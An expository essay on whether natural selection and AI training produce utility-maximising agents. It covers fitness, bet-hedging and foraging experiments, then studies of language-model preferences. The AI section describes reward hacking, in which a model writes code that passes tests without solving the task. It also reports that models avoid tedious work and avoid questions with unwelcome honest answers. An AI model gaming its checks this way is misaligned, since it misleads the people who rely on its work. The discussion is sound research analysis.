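*Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity* (Dieckmann and Ferrière, 2004) says that only a few years earlier, most evolutionary ecologists expected adaptation to maximise some suitable measure of fitness, such as a population's growth rate. An older version of the idea is that selection raises a population's average fitness. *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?* (Lehmann, Alger and Weibull, 2015) says this holds if a single gene controls the trait and no organism's success depends on what others do. It often fails when several genes are involved.

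Selection can fail to make every member of a population as fit as possible, even when only one gene is involved. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene resist malaria, while people with two copies have sickle-cell disease. Where malaria is common, it is best to have exactly one copy. But on average only half the children of two parents with one copy each will also have exactly one, so selection can't produce a population in which everyone does.

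Competition can leave the average member of a population worse off. A tree that outgrows its neighbours gets more light, so selection favours height until every tree is tall. The trees then share the same sunlight as before, but each has had to use energy to grow a tall trunk.

Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, defends only a weaker claim, that at any given time selection favours the fittest of the traits then available. Lehmann and his colleagues work with invasion fitness, the rate at which a mutant gene spreads while it is still rare. A population is in a stable state when no available mutant could spread. The quantity selection maximises here is a property of a gene over many generations, not of an animal making a choice. *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2015) concludes that it may be a mistake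 to look for a universal maximisation principle justified by theory alone. It recommends looking for principles that hold under certain conditions, then showing that a particular trait evolved under them.

### Good years and bad years

The type with the higher average number of offspring, the obvious measure of fitness, can grow more slowly in the long run. For example, two types of annual plant might set seed without mating, in a place where good and bad years are equally likely. The risky type leaves 3 offspring per plant in a good year and 0.5 in a bad one, a mean of 1.75. The steady type leaves 1.4 every year. Over one good year and one bad year, the risky type multiplies by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, while the steady type multiplies by 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96. The risky type's geometric mean, the constant yearly rate that would give the same growth, is √1.5, or about 1.22, compared with 1.4 for the steady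 type.

After ten good years and ten bad ones, each risky founder has about 58 descendants and each steady founder about 837. The risky type can still be ahead if it gets enough good years, which happens in about a quarter of possible histories after 20 years but only about 7% after 100. It becomes so numerous in those few histories that its expected population is always higher, even though it will almost certainly end up as a negligible share of the plants. Biologists call it bet-hedging when a type, like the steady one here, gives up some average success to do less badly in bad years.

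This result depends on all the risky plants having their good and bad years together. Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, distinguishes aggregate risk, such as a harsh winter that hits everyone, from idiosyncratic risk, such as a predator that catches some animals and misses others. If each risky plant instead has its own good or bad year, depending on whether a rabbit finds it, the good and bad years average out across a large population. The risky type then leaves about 1.75 offspring per plant every year and now beats the steady type, even though the odds for any single plant are the same as before.

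In 1977 the biologist John Gillespie published rough formulas for both cases. Fitness is the mean minus half the variance if all the risk is shared, and the mean minus the variance divided by the population size if none of it is. The risky plant's variance is about 1.56, so its fitness is about 0.97 with shared risk, and just under 1.75 with separate risks in a population of a thousand. The first figure is well below the exact 1.22 because the variation is large for such an approximation, but the formulas still correctly put fitness below 1.4 with shared risk and above 1.4 with separate risks.

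Okasha uses an example from the economist Arthur Robson to show that this can lead to choices that look irrational. In lottery A, a single coin toss decides whether everyone in the population leaves 9 offspring or everyone leaves 1. In lottery B, each individual tosses its own coin and leaves either 8.5 or 1. An individual that counts only its own offspring should prefer A, which has the same odds and a bigger prize. But in the long run, a population playing A grows by a factor of √(9 × 1) = 3 a year, while one playing B grows by a factor of 4.75. Selection therefore favours individuals that choose B. If their utility depends only on their own number of offspring, these individuals violate dominance and, with it, the independence axiom.

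Another economist, Curry, replied in 2001 that the choices fit expected utility theory if utility depends on an individual's number of offspring relative to the population's average that year. Nine offspring make up a larger share of the next generation when the neighbours have five each than when they also have nine. Once a population has reached the evolutionary optimum, its members choose like expected utility maximisers who care about their relative number of offspring.

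Describing the outcomes more fully removes the inconsistency, as it did with the fruit and the polite dinner guest. Okasha accepts the mathematics but doubts that many animals could keep track of everyone else's offspring. If evolution can only make animals care about their own offspring, or about food and sex, he expects some violations of expected utility theory.

The argument also depends on how the model treats time. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, report that the difference between shared and separate risk disappears if births and deaths happen continuously at rates that don't depend on age, but generally returns if the rates do depend on age, as they do for most animals. They also review experiments in which people were warier of a risk they shared with others, even if they shared it only with other participants in the laboratory.

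### Where fitness and utility part

Okasha sees a close parallel between biology and Allais's view of risk. Suppose an animal can have 5 units of food for certain or an even chance of 1 or 9. Selection might favour the certain 5 because each extra unit of food adds fewer offspring, much as each extra unit of money adds less utility. But if the risk is shared, selection favours the certain 5 even when offspring rise in exact proportion to food, because variation is itself a disadvantage. Allais likewise thought people could be cautious both because u curves and because they dislike variation itself.

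If all the risk is shared, selection maximises the expected logarithm of the number of offspring, so an animal with Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic utility would make the best choices. Okasha points out that no single utility curve leads to the best choices when some risks are shared and others are separate, which is the situation most animals face.

Schulz divides the supposed parallel between fitness and utility into two claims. The first is that they often rank options in the same way, because animals that want what is good for them leave more descendants. He thinks this is plausible within limits, though in a species with culture, a taste for whatever is popular may spread even if it doesn't benefit those who have it. The second is that biologists use fitness in the same way that economists use utility. Schulz thinks this claim is weaker, although it looks more obvious because in both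 sciences the option with the highest number wins.

One difference is that selection can fail to reach the best option. Suppose that birds with 10 mm bills have a fitness of 1.2, those with 11 mm bills 1.1 and those with 12 mm bills 1.3, and that no mutation changes a bill by more than 1 mm. Selection will tend to keep the population at 10 mm, because the intermediate 11 mm bills have lower fitness. An agent choosing among the three lengths to maximise fitness would pick 12 mm.

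Schulz mainly compares two ways of changing the scores. The first is niche construction, in which animals change their surroundings instead of themselves. Prairie dogs, for example, cope with extreme temperatures by living in tunnels rather than by becoming hardier. Biologists see nothing wrong with this, but economists and philosophers are suspicious of the second way, which they call adaptive preferences. People sometimes change what they want to match what they have, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The suspicion makes sense because the fox gains nothing by his original standards, whereas the prairie dogs leave more descendants, which is how their success was measured all along.

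Fitness numbers also mean something different from utility numbers. Biologists can compare the fitness of two animals, but nobody can compare two people's utility functions in this way. Okasha adds that the size of a difference in fitness is meaningful even without lotteries to measure it.

### Food before dusk

An animal's utility for food can depend on its condition. Suppose a small bird must eat 10 units by dusk to survive a winter night. It can feed at a bush that always provides 8 units or at one that provides 4 or 12 with equal probability, which also averages 8. The bird will certainly die if it chooses the steady bush but has an even chance of surviving if it chooses the other, so it should gamble. If it needs only 7 units, the steady bush makes survival certain, and gambling would halve its chances.

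A utility function that scores only the amount of food can't fit both choices. The first requires 0.5u(4) + 0.5u(12) > u(8), and the second requires the reverse. But a function that gives 1 to surviving the night and 0 to dying fits both and predicts when the bird should switch.

Thomas Caraco and his colleagues tested this on yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds that need more energy in the cold. In their 1990 study, the birds preferred a variable number of seeds at 1°C and a constant number at 19°C, as the theory predicts. Experiments on other species have often failed to find this switch, possibly because few animals live so close to starvation that a single day's food determines whether they survive.

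### Why evolution would build a utility function

*The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) argues that utility functions evolved because animals meet situations too new or too complicated for them to inherit the right response to every one. Robson and Robalino compare evolution to the owner of a firm and the animal to a manager who knows more about the daily business. Many generations of ancestors have in effect tested which foods keep an animal healthy, but only the animal can find out where the berries are this week. An animal that inherits a score for each food and learns the odds of finding that food in each place can use both kinds of information.

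Scores also save space. An animal that might have to choose between any two of 100 foods would need 4,950 instructions, one for each pair, but only 100 scores, one for each food. Robson's other comparison is with Deep Blue, the chess computer, which couldn't search to the end of the game and so scored positions by features such as the pieces left on the board.

In both papers, the reason an animal wouldn't simply value offspring is that it will never have enough of them to learn from. Robson and Robalino imagine a diet A that leads to 2 offspring with probability 2/3 and 1 offspring otherwise, and a diet B with the odds reversed. An animal tries each diet once, then sticks with the one that produced more offspring, or tosses a coin if they tied. It ends up with the worse diet a third of the time, so after the trials it averages about 1.56 offspring, compared with 1.67 for an animal born with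 a taste for A.

Animals can learn odds. Robson cites a 1978 experiment in which John Krebs, Alex Kacelnik and Peter Taylor gave great tits a choice between two feeding places with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some food early to find out which place was better, and their food intake came within 5% of the highest that any strategy could achieve.

The philosopher Jack Vromen criticises the whole account in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*. He finds it hard to believe that our ancestors faced problems even remotely like Robson's, such as repeated gambles in which a new and better gamble occasionally appears. Robson offers no evidence that they did. Vromen also complains that Robson ignores rival evolutionary theories, in which animals and people rely on specialised mechanisms or quick rules of thumb instead of a general ability to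 pursue preferences. But he rejects the charge that using economics to justify economics is circular, since the calculation could have shown that some other kind of decision-maker leaves more descendants, and he allows that Robson's conclusions may be right.

The great tits partly answer this by showing that some wild species can deal with a problem of the kind Robson describes. But they don't show that such problems gave rise to utility functions. Robson describes the birds as using rules of thumb, so Vromen's rival theories would also predict their success.

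Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, gives a more general reason for animals to have preferences, by which he means internal states that represent how valuable an animal's options are. An animal can do many things with one body, each with its own benefits and drawbacks. Going to the waterhole provides water but no food, takes time and energy, and may mean meeting a predator. Preferences help the animal choose efficiently between these activities.

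Taken alone, this argument implies that animals should have complete and consistent preferences, but Spurrett says that none do. Representing values takes resources, and the body's signals are ambiguous. Salt receptors, for example, respond to the amount of sodium already in the body as well as to the food. An animal might have detailed preferences about what to eat, yet switch between eating and sleeping without using preferences. Spurrett's argument therefore predicts that animals will resemble maximisers in some parts of their lives but not in others.

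### Valuing things other than offspring

Small numbers of offspring explain why an animal needs other signs of success, but not why it should still care about food or comfort when it has good evidence about its offspring. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, explain this by the limits on what an animal knows and what it can inherit. If an animal knew everything its ancestors' experience implied, valuing fitness alone would be best. If it could inherit the right response to everything it might observe, it could be an automaton. When neither is true, the best utility function is fitness plus a term for the action itself.

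Suppose an animal digs for roots. Each hour of digging raises its fitness by σ, but digging for x hours also lowers its fitness by x²/2. The net gain is σx − x²/2, so the best number of hours equals the best estimate of σ. Its ancestors' experience suggests that σ is 2, and its own observations suggest 4. If both deserve equal weight, the best estimate is 3. But the animal has no access to its ancestors' experience, so if it valued only fitness, it would dig for four hours.

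Now add 2x − x²/2 to its utility function, so that it enjoys the first two hours of digging for their own sake and increasingly dislikes any more. It now maximises

(4x − x²/2) + (2x − x²/2) = 6x − x²,

which is highest at x = 3. By its own estimate the animal is giving up offspring for a shorter day, but it ends up with the number of hours that is best for its fitness. If its observations had been too gloomy instead, the same term would have made it dig for longer than they justified. Our liking for warmth or prestige might correct our judgement in a similar way, though the model doesn't tell us which of our tastes do so.

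### When success depends on others

Both of these arguments concern an animal on its own. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, shows that animals which want exactly what selection rewards can lose to animals which want something else. In her example, pairs of individuals fish in the same lake. If one puts in effort x and the other puts in y, the first has fitness

w(x, y) = (10 − y/2)x − x²,

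so each does worse when the other fishes harder. Two fitness-maximisers each choose an effort of 4 and get a fitness of 16.

Now suppose that a few spiteful individuals appear, who value their own fitness minus half of their opponent's, and that everyone can tell what kind of opponent they face. A spiteful individual fishes harder, at about 4.52, and a fitness-maximiser facing one cuts back to about 3.87 because fewer fish are left. The spiteful individual gets about 16.02 and the fitness-maximiser about 14.98. While spite is rare, nearly everyone meets fitness-maximisers, so the spiteful do slightly better than the rest and spread.

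The spiteful individual gains because its opponent responds by fishing less. If the opponent couldn't tell that it was spiteful and kept fishing at 4, the spiteful individual would choose 4.5 and get only 15.75. Whether evolution produces fitness-maximisers therefore depends partly on how well animals can recognise each other's dispositions.

Lehmann and his co-authors ask whether evolved animals will look as if they are maximising some goal. They model a population divided into many small groups, with some migration between them. They find no simple goal that works in general, because selection maximises the spread of a gene over many generations, and an animal's neighbours may carry the same gene.

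When selection is weak, so that differences in behaviour have little effect on fitness, individuals in a stable population behave as if they valued a weighted combination of their own payoff, the payoff the group would get if everyone acted as they do, and how far they are ahead of their neighbours. The weights depend on the structure of the population. An animal with this goal behaves as if it were maximising a utility function, but that function is neither selfish nor equal to its fitness.

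### What animals choose in experiments

Monkeys have done well on tests like the ones economists use to study consumer choice. In 2017 Alexandre Pastor-Bernier, Charles Plott and Wolfram Schultz published a study in which rhesus monkeys chose repeatedly between bundles containing different amounts of two drinks. The monkeys gave up some of one drink for more of the other at fairly regular rates. Their preferences were transitive and stayed consistent when the researchers changed the number of bundles on offer. A monkey didn't always make the same choice between the same bundles, so these claims are about how often it chose each one.

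In a 2006 study, Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos taught capuchin monkeys to buy food with tokens. When the researchers made one food cheaper and reduced the monkeys' budgets to compensate, the monkeys bought more of the cheaper food, as consistent shoppers should. Their choices between gambles were less consistent. One experimenter showed a monkey one piece of apple and half the time added another. A second experimenter showed two pieces and half the time took one away. Both gave 1.5 pieces on average, but the monkeys chose the first experimenter about 71% of the time. The researchers compared this with the human dislike of losses. Alan Silberberg and colleagues argued in 2008 that the monkeys may instead have disliked waiting while the experimenter took a piece away.

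Robson and Robalino describe an experiment that looked for utility inside the brain. William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Wolfram Schultz offered two monkeys a choice between a gamble on juice and a guaranteed amount, and varied the guaranteed amount until each monkey was indifferent. They used these choices to calculate a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function for each monkey, which correctly predicted its choices between other gambles. They then gave the monkeys unexpected juice and recorded the neurons that release dopamine. The firing rates rose with the amount of juice in much the same pattern as the calculated utilities.

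Robson and Robalino take this as evidence that utility exists in the brain and drives choice, which would make the monkeys something like explicit maximisers. The match is striking, but it comes from two animals and one kind of reward. Robson and Robalino also acknowledge that neuroscientists still disagree about whether dopamine mainly helps animals learn or makes them want things. A signal used for learning could follow the same curve without driving choice.

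Other experiments have found animals making the same sorts of inconsistent choices as people. Okasha mentions rats that violate the independence axiom in roughly the way people do. In 2001 Thomas Waite reported on grey jays choosing between one raisin placed 28 cm inside a tube, two raisins at 42 cm and three at 56 cm. Going further into the tube presumably feels more dangerous. The jays preferred one raisin to two and two to three, but they did not prefer one to three, so their preferences were not transitive.

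Even an organism without a brain can change its preference between two options when a third is added. In 2011 Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman published experiments on a slime mould, a single-celled organism that spreads towards food and avoids light. Given a choice between a 3% oatmeal mixture in the dark and a 5% mixture in the light, it chose each about equally often. The researchers then added a decoy, a 1% mixture in the dark, plainly worse than the 3% mixture. The slime mould now chose the 3% mixture more than three times as often as the 5% one. Its preferences between pairs were transitive, but no fixed score for each food can explain why adding the decoy changed its choices between the other two so much.

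Robson and Robalino give a reason why evolution might produce something of this kind. Suppose an animal can sort meals only into "large" and "small". If two meals fall into the same category, it has to guess which is larger. It makes the fewest mistakes when the dividing line is the median, so that half of all meals count as large. It then picks the smaller meal a quarter of the time. With nine dividing lines in the best places, it would do so 5% of the time.

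If the animal moves somewhere with much bigger meals, its old dividing line becomes useless, because every meal counts as large. It will do better if the line moves with its experience. An animal with a limited nervous system may therefore do best by judging each option against the others it has met, which means it will score the same meal differently in different places. This argument is close to resource-rational analysis, with natural selection in place of practice. It explains why animals might compare options instead of giving each a fixed score, but it doesn't predict which way a particular decoy will shift their choices.

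### Hunger and future meals

Some biologists reply that many of these choices only look irrational because the experimenter has left something out. Animals can't read instructions as human participants can, so they must learn about the options by eating from them, which changes how hungry they are. In 2004, Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Lorena Pompilio and Alex Kacelnik found that adding a poor option changed how starlings chose between two better ones, as in earlier decoy experiments, but also changed how much the birds had eaten. When the researchers removed the difference in food intake, the effect of the decoy disappeared.

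In 2014, John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston proved that an animal which gets food as fast as possible may still violate transitivity and respond to apparently irrelevant options, because what is on offer now can be a clue to what will be on offer soon.

A simple case shows how. Food A provides 10 units and takes 10 minutes to eat, and food B provides 6 units and takes 4 minutes. Time spent eating is time not spent finding other food, so each minute costs the animal whatever it could otherwise expect to find:

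| Food | Worth if other food comes at 0.5 units a minute | Worth if other food comes at 0.9 units a minute |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 9 = 1 |
| B | 6 − 2 = 4 | 6 − 3.6 = 2.4 |
| C (2 units in 2 minutes) | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 |

Suppose C grows only in rich places, where food comes at the higher rate. An animal that sees only A and B should take A, and one that sees all three should take B. It should never eat C, but the presence of C means that the animal's time is valuable. Similarly, if each pair of foods is evidence of a different sort of place, the best choices from the three pairs can form a cycle.

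This reply works well for the starlings, because the effect vanished when the researchers changed the birds' food intake. For the slime mould and the jays it is only a possibility. It also defends the opening claim about selection better than the one about choice. Selection may have given an animal an excellent rule for the wild, but if the animal applies that rule in a laboratory where C means nothing, it gets less food and so isn't maximising its intake in the experiment.

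### Maximisation as a working tool

Biologists have a practical reason to keep the concept even if no animal fits it exactly. They rarely know the genes or neural mechanisms behind a behaviour, but they can often work out what the best behaviour would be and compare it with what the animal does.

Robson uses the example of the marginal value theorem, which the ecologist Eric Charnov published in 1976. An animal feeding in patches that gradually run out has to decide when to leave for the next one. The theorem implies that it should leave when the rate at which the patch provides food falls to the best average rate the animal can achieve overall, including travel time. Suppose that successive minutes in a patch provide 10, 7, 5, 4, 2 and 1 units. If the next patch is one minute away, the animal does best to leave after two minutes, with 17 units in three minutes including travel. If the next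 patch is four minutes away, it does best to leave after four, with 26 units in eight minutes. An observer can test whether real animals stay longer when patches are further apart, without knowing how they decide.

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked the habits of mind they thought went with such models. They objected to a faith in selection "as an optimizing agent", which they said led biologists to break an organism into separate traits and invent an adaptive story for each. Some of the variation between organisms may have little to do with selection. The neutral theory had already proposed that selection has little or no role in most differences in DNA and protein sequences (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

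*Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* replies that biologists can use optimality models without believing that selection is the only important influence on evolution, or that animals usually behave optimally. If foragers leave food patches too early, a biologist can still use the model to measure how far they fall short, then try to explain why.

Schoemaker's *The quest for optimality* (1991) examines optimality in economics, physics, chemistry and biology. He warns that the idea is so flexible that researchers may search selectively for confirming evidence, rationalise their results afterwards and confuse prediction with explanation. If a forager leaves after three minutes instead of the predicted four, a biologist can add a constraint, such as danger from hawks, that makes three minutes optimal. If it stays for five, she can suppose instead that travelling is dangerous.

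*Evolution of innate behavioral strategies through competitive population dynamics* describes "survival of the fittest" as somewhat tautologous, because we call organisms the fittest when we see them survive and proliferate. If fitness means whatever the survivors had, selection maximises it only in the trivial sense that every machine maximises Dewey's utility function. Researchers usually avoid this by choosing a measure in advance, such as the amount of food an animal gets per minute.

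Researchers can test an added constraint separately, just as they can test the effort of thinking. They did this when they controlled the starlings' hunger. If a forager leaves its patch a minute early because of hawks, foragers on islands without hawks should stay longer, at least after enough generations there to lose their fear.

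## How well the assumption describes trained AI systems

Developers build most of today's AI agents from language models, which generate text one word or word fragment at a time. They first train a model to predict human writing, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for good answers and finished tasks. This training does not imply that the finished model wants reward, or even that it maximises anything.

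### What reward does to a system

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made this point in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. For example, an agent that had learned to find and eat pizza would qualify if it would give up the pizza to get the reward. The definition concerns only choices, so it includes an agent that merely behaves as if it maximises reward. Turner doubts that training generally produces such agents, because of the way the training algorithm uses reward.

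Suppose a cleaning robot reaches a junction and turns left, towards the kitchen, half the time. It has a score for each turn, and its chance of turning left is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the left score minus the right score. REINFORCE, one of the simplest training algorithms, waits for the robot to act and then changes each score by

step size × reward × (the rate at which raising that score raises the log-probability of the action taken).

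If the step size and the reward are both 1, a single left turn raises the left score by 0.5 and lowers the right score by 0.5, so the chance of turning left goes from 50% to 73%. If the reward is 0, the scores stay the same. Turner describes reward as chiselling habits of thought into a system. The reward only sets the size of the change to the robot, and the robot doesn't need to observe, predict or represent it.

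The reward also doesn't determine what the robot has learned. It may have a habit of turning left, a liking for the smell of crumbs, a desire for clean floors or a desire for reward. As long as the crumbs are always in the kitchen, all of these earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour one over another. Natural selection similarly favoured animals with more descendants, but it produced desires for other things, such as sugar.

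In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to "model-free" policy-gradient algorithms such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a system's actions without teaching it to predict their results. A system that learned to predict reward and then searched for the plan with the highest prediction would explicitly maximise predicted reward. The pseudonymous writer Gwern disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The LessWrong question *When is reward ever the optimization target* asked for proofs or experiments that would settle which algorithms those are.

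Some of Turner's critics say that language models do aim at reward, and cite reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the grading, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Reward hacking shows that training can teach a model to put the grade before the task. But if cheating earned reward during training, the algorithm would have reinforced cheating whether or not the model cared about reward. To distinguish a habit of cheating from a desire for reward, an experimenter would have to offer the model reward that its usual tricks can't get.

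### Training for long tasks

Training might still produce a system that pursues some goal other than reward. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) are sceptical. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, they describe a language model as a dynamical system, one that moves from state to state by a fixed rule, and point out that only a vanishingly small share of dynamical systems optimise a fixed objective. They therefore think it will take considerable effort to make an AI act as an optimiser.

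The LessWrong writer RobertM disputed this argument in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), and had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 write part of the rebuttal. Systems that produce grammatical English are also a vanishingly small share of dynamical systems, yet training produces them. RobertM accepts that considerable effort may be necessary, but AI companies are making that effort because they want systems that can solve very hard problems over long periods. A model that loses track of its aim halfway through a day's work will fail at the task, and training will select against whatever caused the lapse.

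The rebuttal succeeds against the argument from rarity. It gives good reason to expect persistence within a task, but weaker reason to expect a single utility function across tasks. One commenter on RobertM's post distinguishes a system's ability to organise many actions towards a result from how well its parts work together, relative to how well they could. Google can do far more now than when it had ten employees, but its parts probably work together less well. Similarly, a model could persistently pursue fixing software one day and planning a wedding the next, yet have no settled trade-off between the two goals.

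### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and two universities looked for such a settled view by asking 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred. The pairs came from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often each model chose each outcome.

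They then fitted a random utility model, in which choices come from one fixed set of scores plus independent noise. Each time the question comes up, outcome x gets a score from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the higher score wins. The chance of choosing x over y is therefore

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

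The scores fitted larger models' choices better. Larger models were also more decisive, and fewer of their preferences formed cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The largest models had cycles in below 1% of triples. Choosing at random would produce them in a quarter of triples, since two of the eight possible results are cycles.

Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a forced choice is a poor way to look for preferential gaps. A model with no preference between a parrot and a kayak still has to name one, and a trivial detail of the wording may determine its choice. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Khan and colleagues added a neutral option to a forced-choice test, and GPT-4o chose it every time. Making a model's chosen option better should never cause it to switch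 to the other one, but in work by Ajayi and colleagues, which the paper also cites, models at every level of capability often switched.

The choices in the tests above had no consequences for the model, but Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, required 20 models to begin the task they chose. In one experiment, a model could do a set number of items or twice as many. Models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors, even when both kinds of work took about the same amount of text. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, and preferred technical work to real estate tasks.

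Wang and colleagues point out that developers often reward models for doing tedious work, so a dislike of it is hard to explain as an intended result of training. This fits Turner's argument that rewarding a behaviour needn't make a system want it. But nobody can say where the dislike came from without testing the models as they were before the reward stage.

As in the earlier study, more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. On questions taken mostly from Quora, the correlation between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67. Some of the weaker models, however, strongly favoured the option in a particular position. Without those models, the correlation weakened to −0.60 on the Quora questions and to −0.25 on professional tasks, where it could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues reply that a preference cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That's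 true, but a model that loses its position bias has not necessarily acquired more orderly values.

### One ranking or several

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether the leftover inconsistency is just noise. They gave seven models with publicly available weights every pair from each of four 50-item lists. Depending on the list, the models had to pick the city with more people, the isotope with the longer half-life, the funnier joke, or the person a runaway car should hit.

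If a model's choices come from one fixed set of scores, with the same amount of noise for every item, they must obey a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. Under this rule, a model that picks A over B and B over C at least half the time each must pick A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Chawla and colleagues found more violations than such scores could explain in nearly every combination of model and task. The violations remained when they kept the wording and order of the options fixed.

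One proposal is that a model contains several consistent rankings and that chance decides which one it uses on a given occasion. Such a mixture can produce cyclic preferences even though no single ranking is cyclic, just as majority voting can on a company board.

To test this, the researchers hid some of the pairs, fitted one ranking or a mixture of up to five to the rest, and predicted the hidden choices. The mixture did at least as well in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the runaway car. The number of rankings varied a great deal. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of 4.9 for the car, while Gemma 4 31B needed one for every task except the jokes, where it needed about three. (Figures near five are doubtful, because five was the most the method allowed, and it recovered five rankings less reliably than four when tested on artificial data.)

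Several rankings do not necessarily mean several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1's main ranking of cities by population put Denver 41st out of 50, but two others put it third, apparently because the model was confused about Denver. A mixture of rankings also cannot explain every failure of transitivity, because in eight of the 28 combinations the fit needed only one ranking but the choices still failed the test. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise affecting several items together could look like a mixture.

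### Portfolios

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve language models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. Each model had to answer with a single letter.

A language model gives each possible next word or letter a number called a logit, and its chance of producing option i is e^(uᵢ/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over everything it might write. Here uᵢ is the logit and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. Buchanan and Foster prove that this rule is exactly equivalent to a random utility model with the logits as utilities. The proof covers any model that picks words this way, so on its own it says no more about a model's preferences than Dewey's function says about a thermostat's. The logits could be completely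 different in the next question. The testable part is whether they fit together across questions, and the economists scored this from 0 to 1:

| Requirement | What the model has to do | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Favour a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 for every model |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as a portfolio gradually goes from worse to better | 1.000 for every model |
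| Transitivity | Rank A above C if it ranks A above B and B above C | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Treat two identical portfolios alike, whichever comes first | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a plainly worse third appears | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The slime mould broke the last requirement when the researchers added a decoy. This requirement is different from the independence axiom, which concerns mixtures of lotteries. A model would score 0.5 if the third portfolio changed the odds between the other two by a factor of three, and 0.122 if it changed them by a factor of about 15. Such a change usually alters how strongly a model favours a portfolio without reversing its choice, so it matters most when two portfolios are nearly tied.

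Buchanan and Foster also fitted a utility function, return − β × (return² + standard deviation²), where a higher β means more caution. All twelve models were cautious, but to different degrees. For example, one portfolio might have a 6% return and a 10% standard deviation, and another 12% and 30%. With Qwen 3 8B's β of 0.0031, they score 5.6 and 8.8, so Qwen should choose the riskier one. With Ministral 3 8B's β of 0.0114, they score 4.4 and 0.1, so Ministral should choose the safer one.

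The economists then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to choose with a particular β, and its later choices closely matched the target. A developer can therefore give a model a chosen utility function, at least for portfolios described by two numbers. The training gave the model a target probability for choosing each option, which is much more specific than a reward for finishing a task.

### How far the results conflict

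Most of the findings of Mazeika and colleagues and of Chawla and colleagues can be true together, even though they look contradictory, because a model can violate strong stochastic transitivity without having any cycles. For example, if a model picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 84% of the time, the rule requires it to pick A over C at least 84% of the time. A model that does so only 69% of the time breaks the rule but still ranks A first and C last.

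The formula that Mazeika and colleagues used can produce these numbers because it allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. If A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 15.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the chances of choosing A over B, B over C and A over C are 60%, 84% and 69%. Chawla and colleagues' test therefore rules out a single ranking with equal noise for every item, but a single ranking with unequal noise could produce some of the violations.

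That explanation doesn't account for true cycles, and Chawla and colleagues found some. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. No single set of scores with independent normal noise can make all three choices more likely than not.

The studies also used different models and items. Chawla and colleagues' largest model had 35 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It was probably much smaller than the companies' leading models, which had the fewest cycles in the other study. The 500 outcomes ranged from a parrot to changes in world poverty, and it is easier to be consistent about things that differ greatly in value. Portfolios are easier still, since a model can rank them by arithmetic. Together, the results suggest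 that more capable models rank outcomes more consistently within a given set of questions. Those rankings may not hold in other settings. Graham and colleagues cite a study by Trhlik and colleagues in which the values a model expressed depended heavily on its task.

### Whether the rankings motivate anything

A consistent ranking might still have no effect on what a model does when it isn't asked to choose. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted rankings of outcomes in four areas: policies, and lives saved among different religions, nationalities and animal species. The rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, so by this measure the models were very consistent.

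Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three AI judges compared the two pieces of writing without seeing the promised outcomes.

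| Version of the prompt | Compared with | How often it won |
|---|---|---|
| Promises an outcome the model ranks high | Promises one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | No such urging | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promises money to a harmful cause | Mentions no cause | 40.5% |

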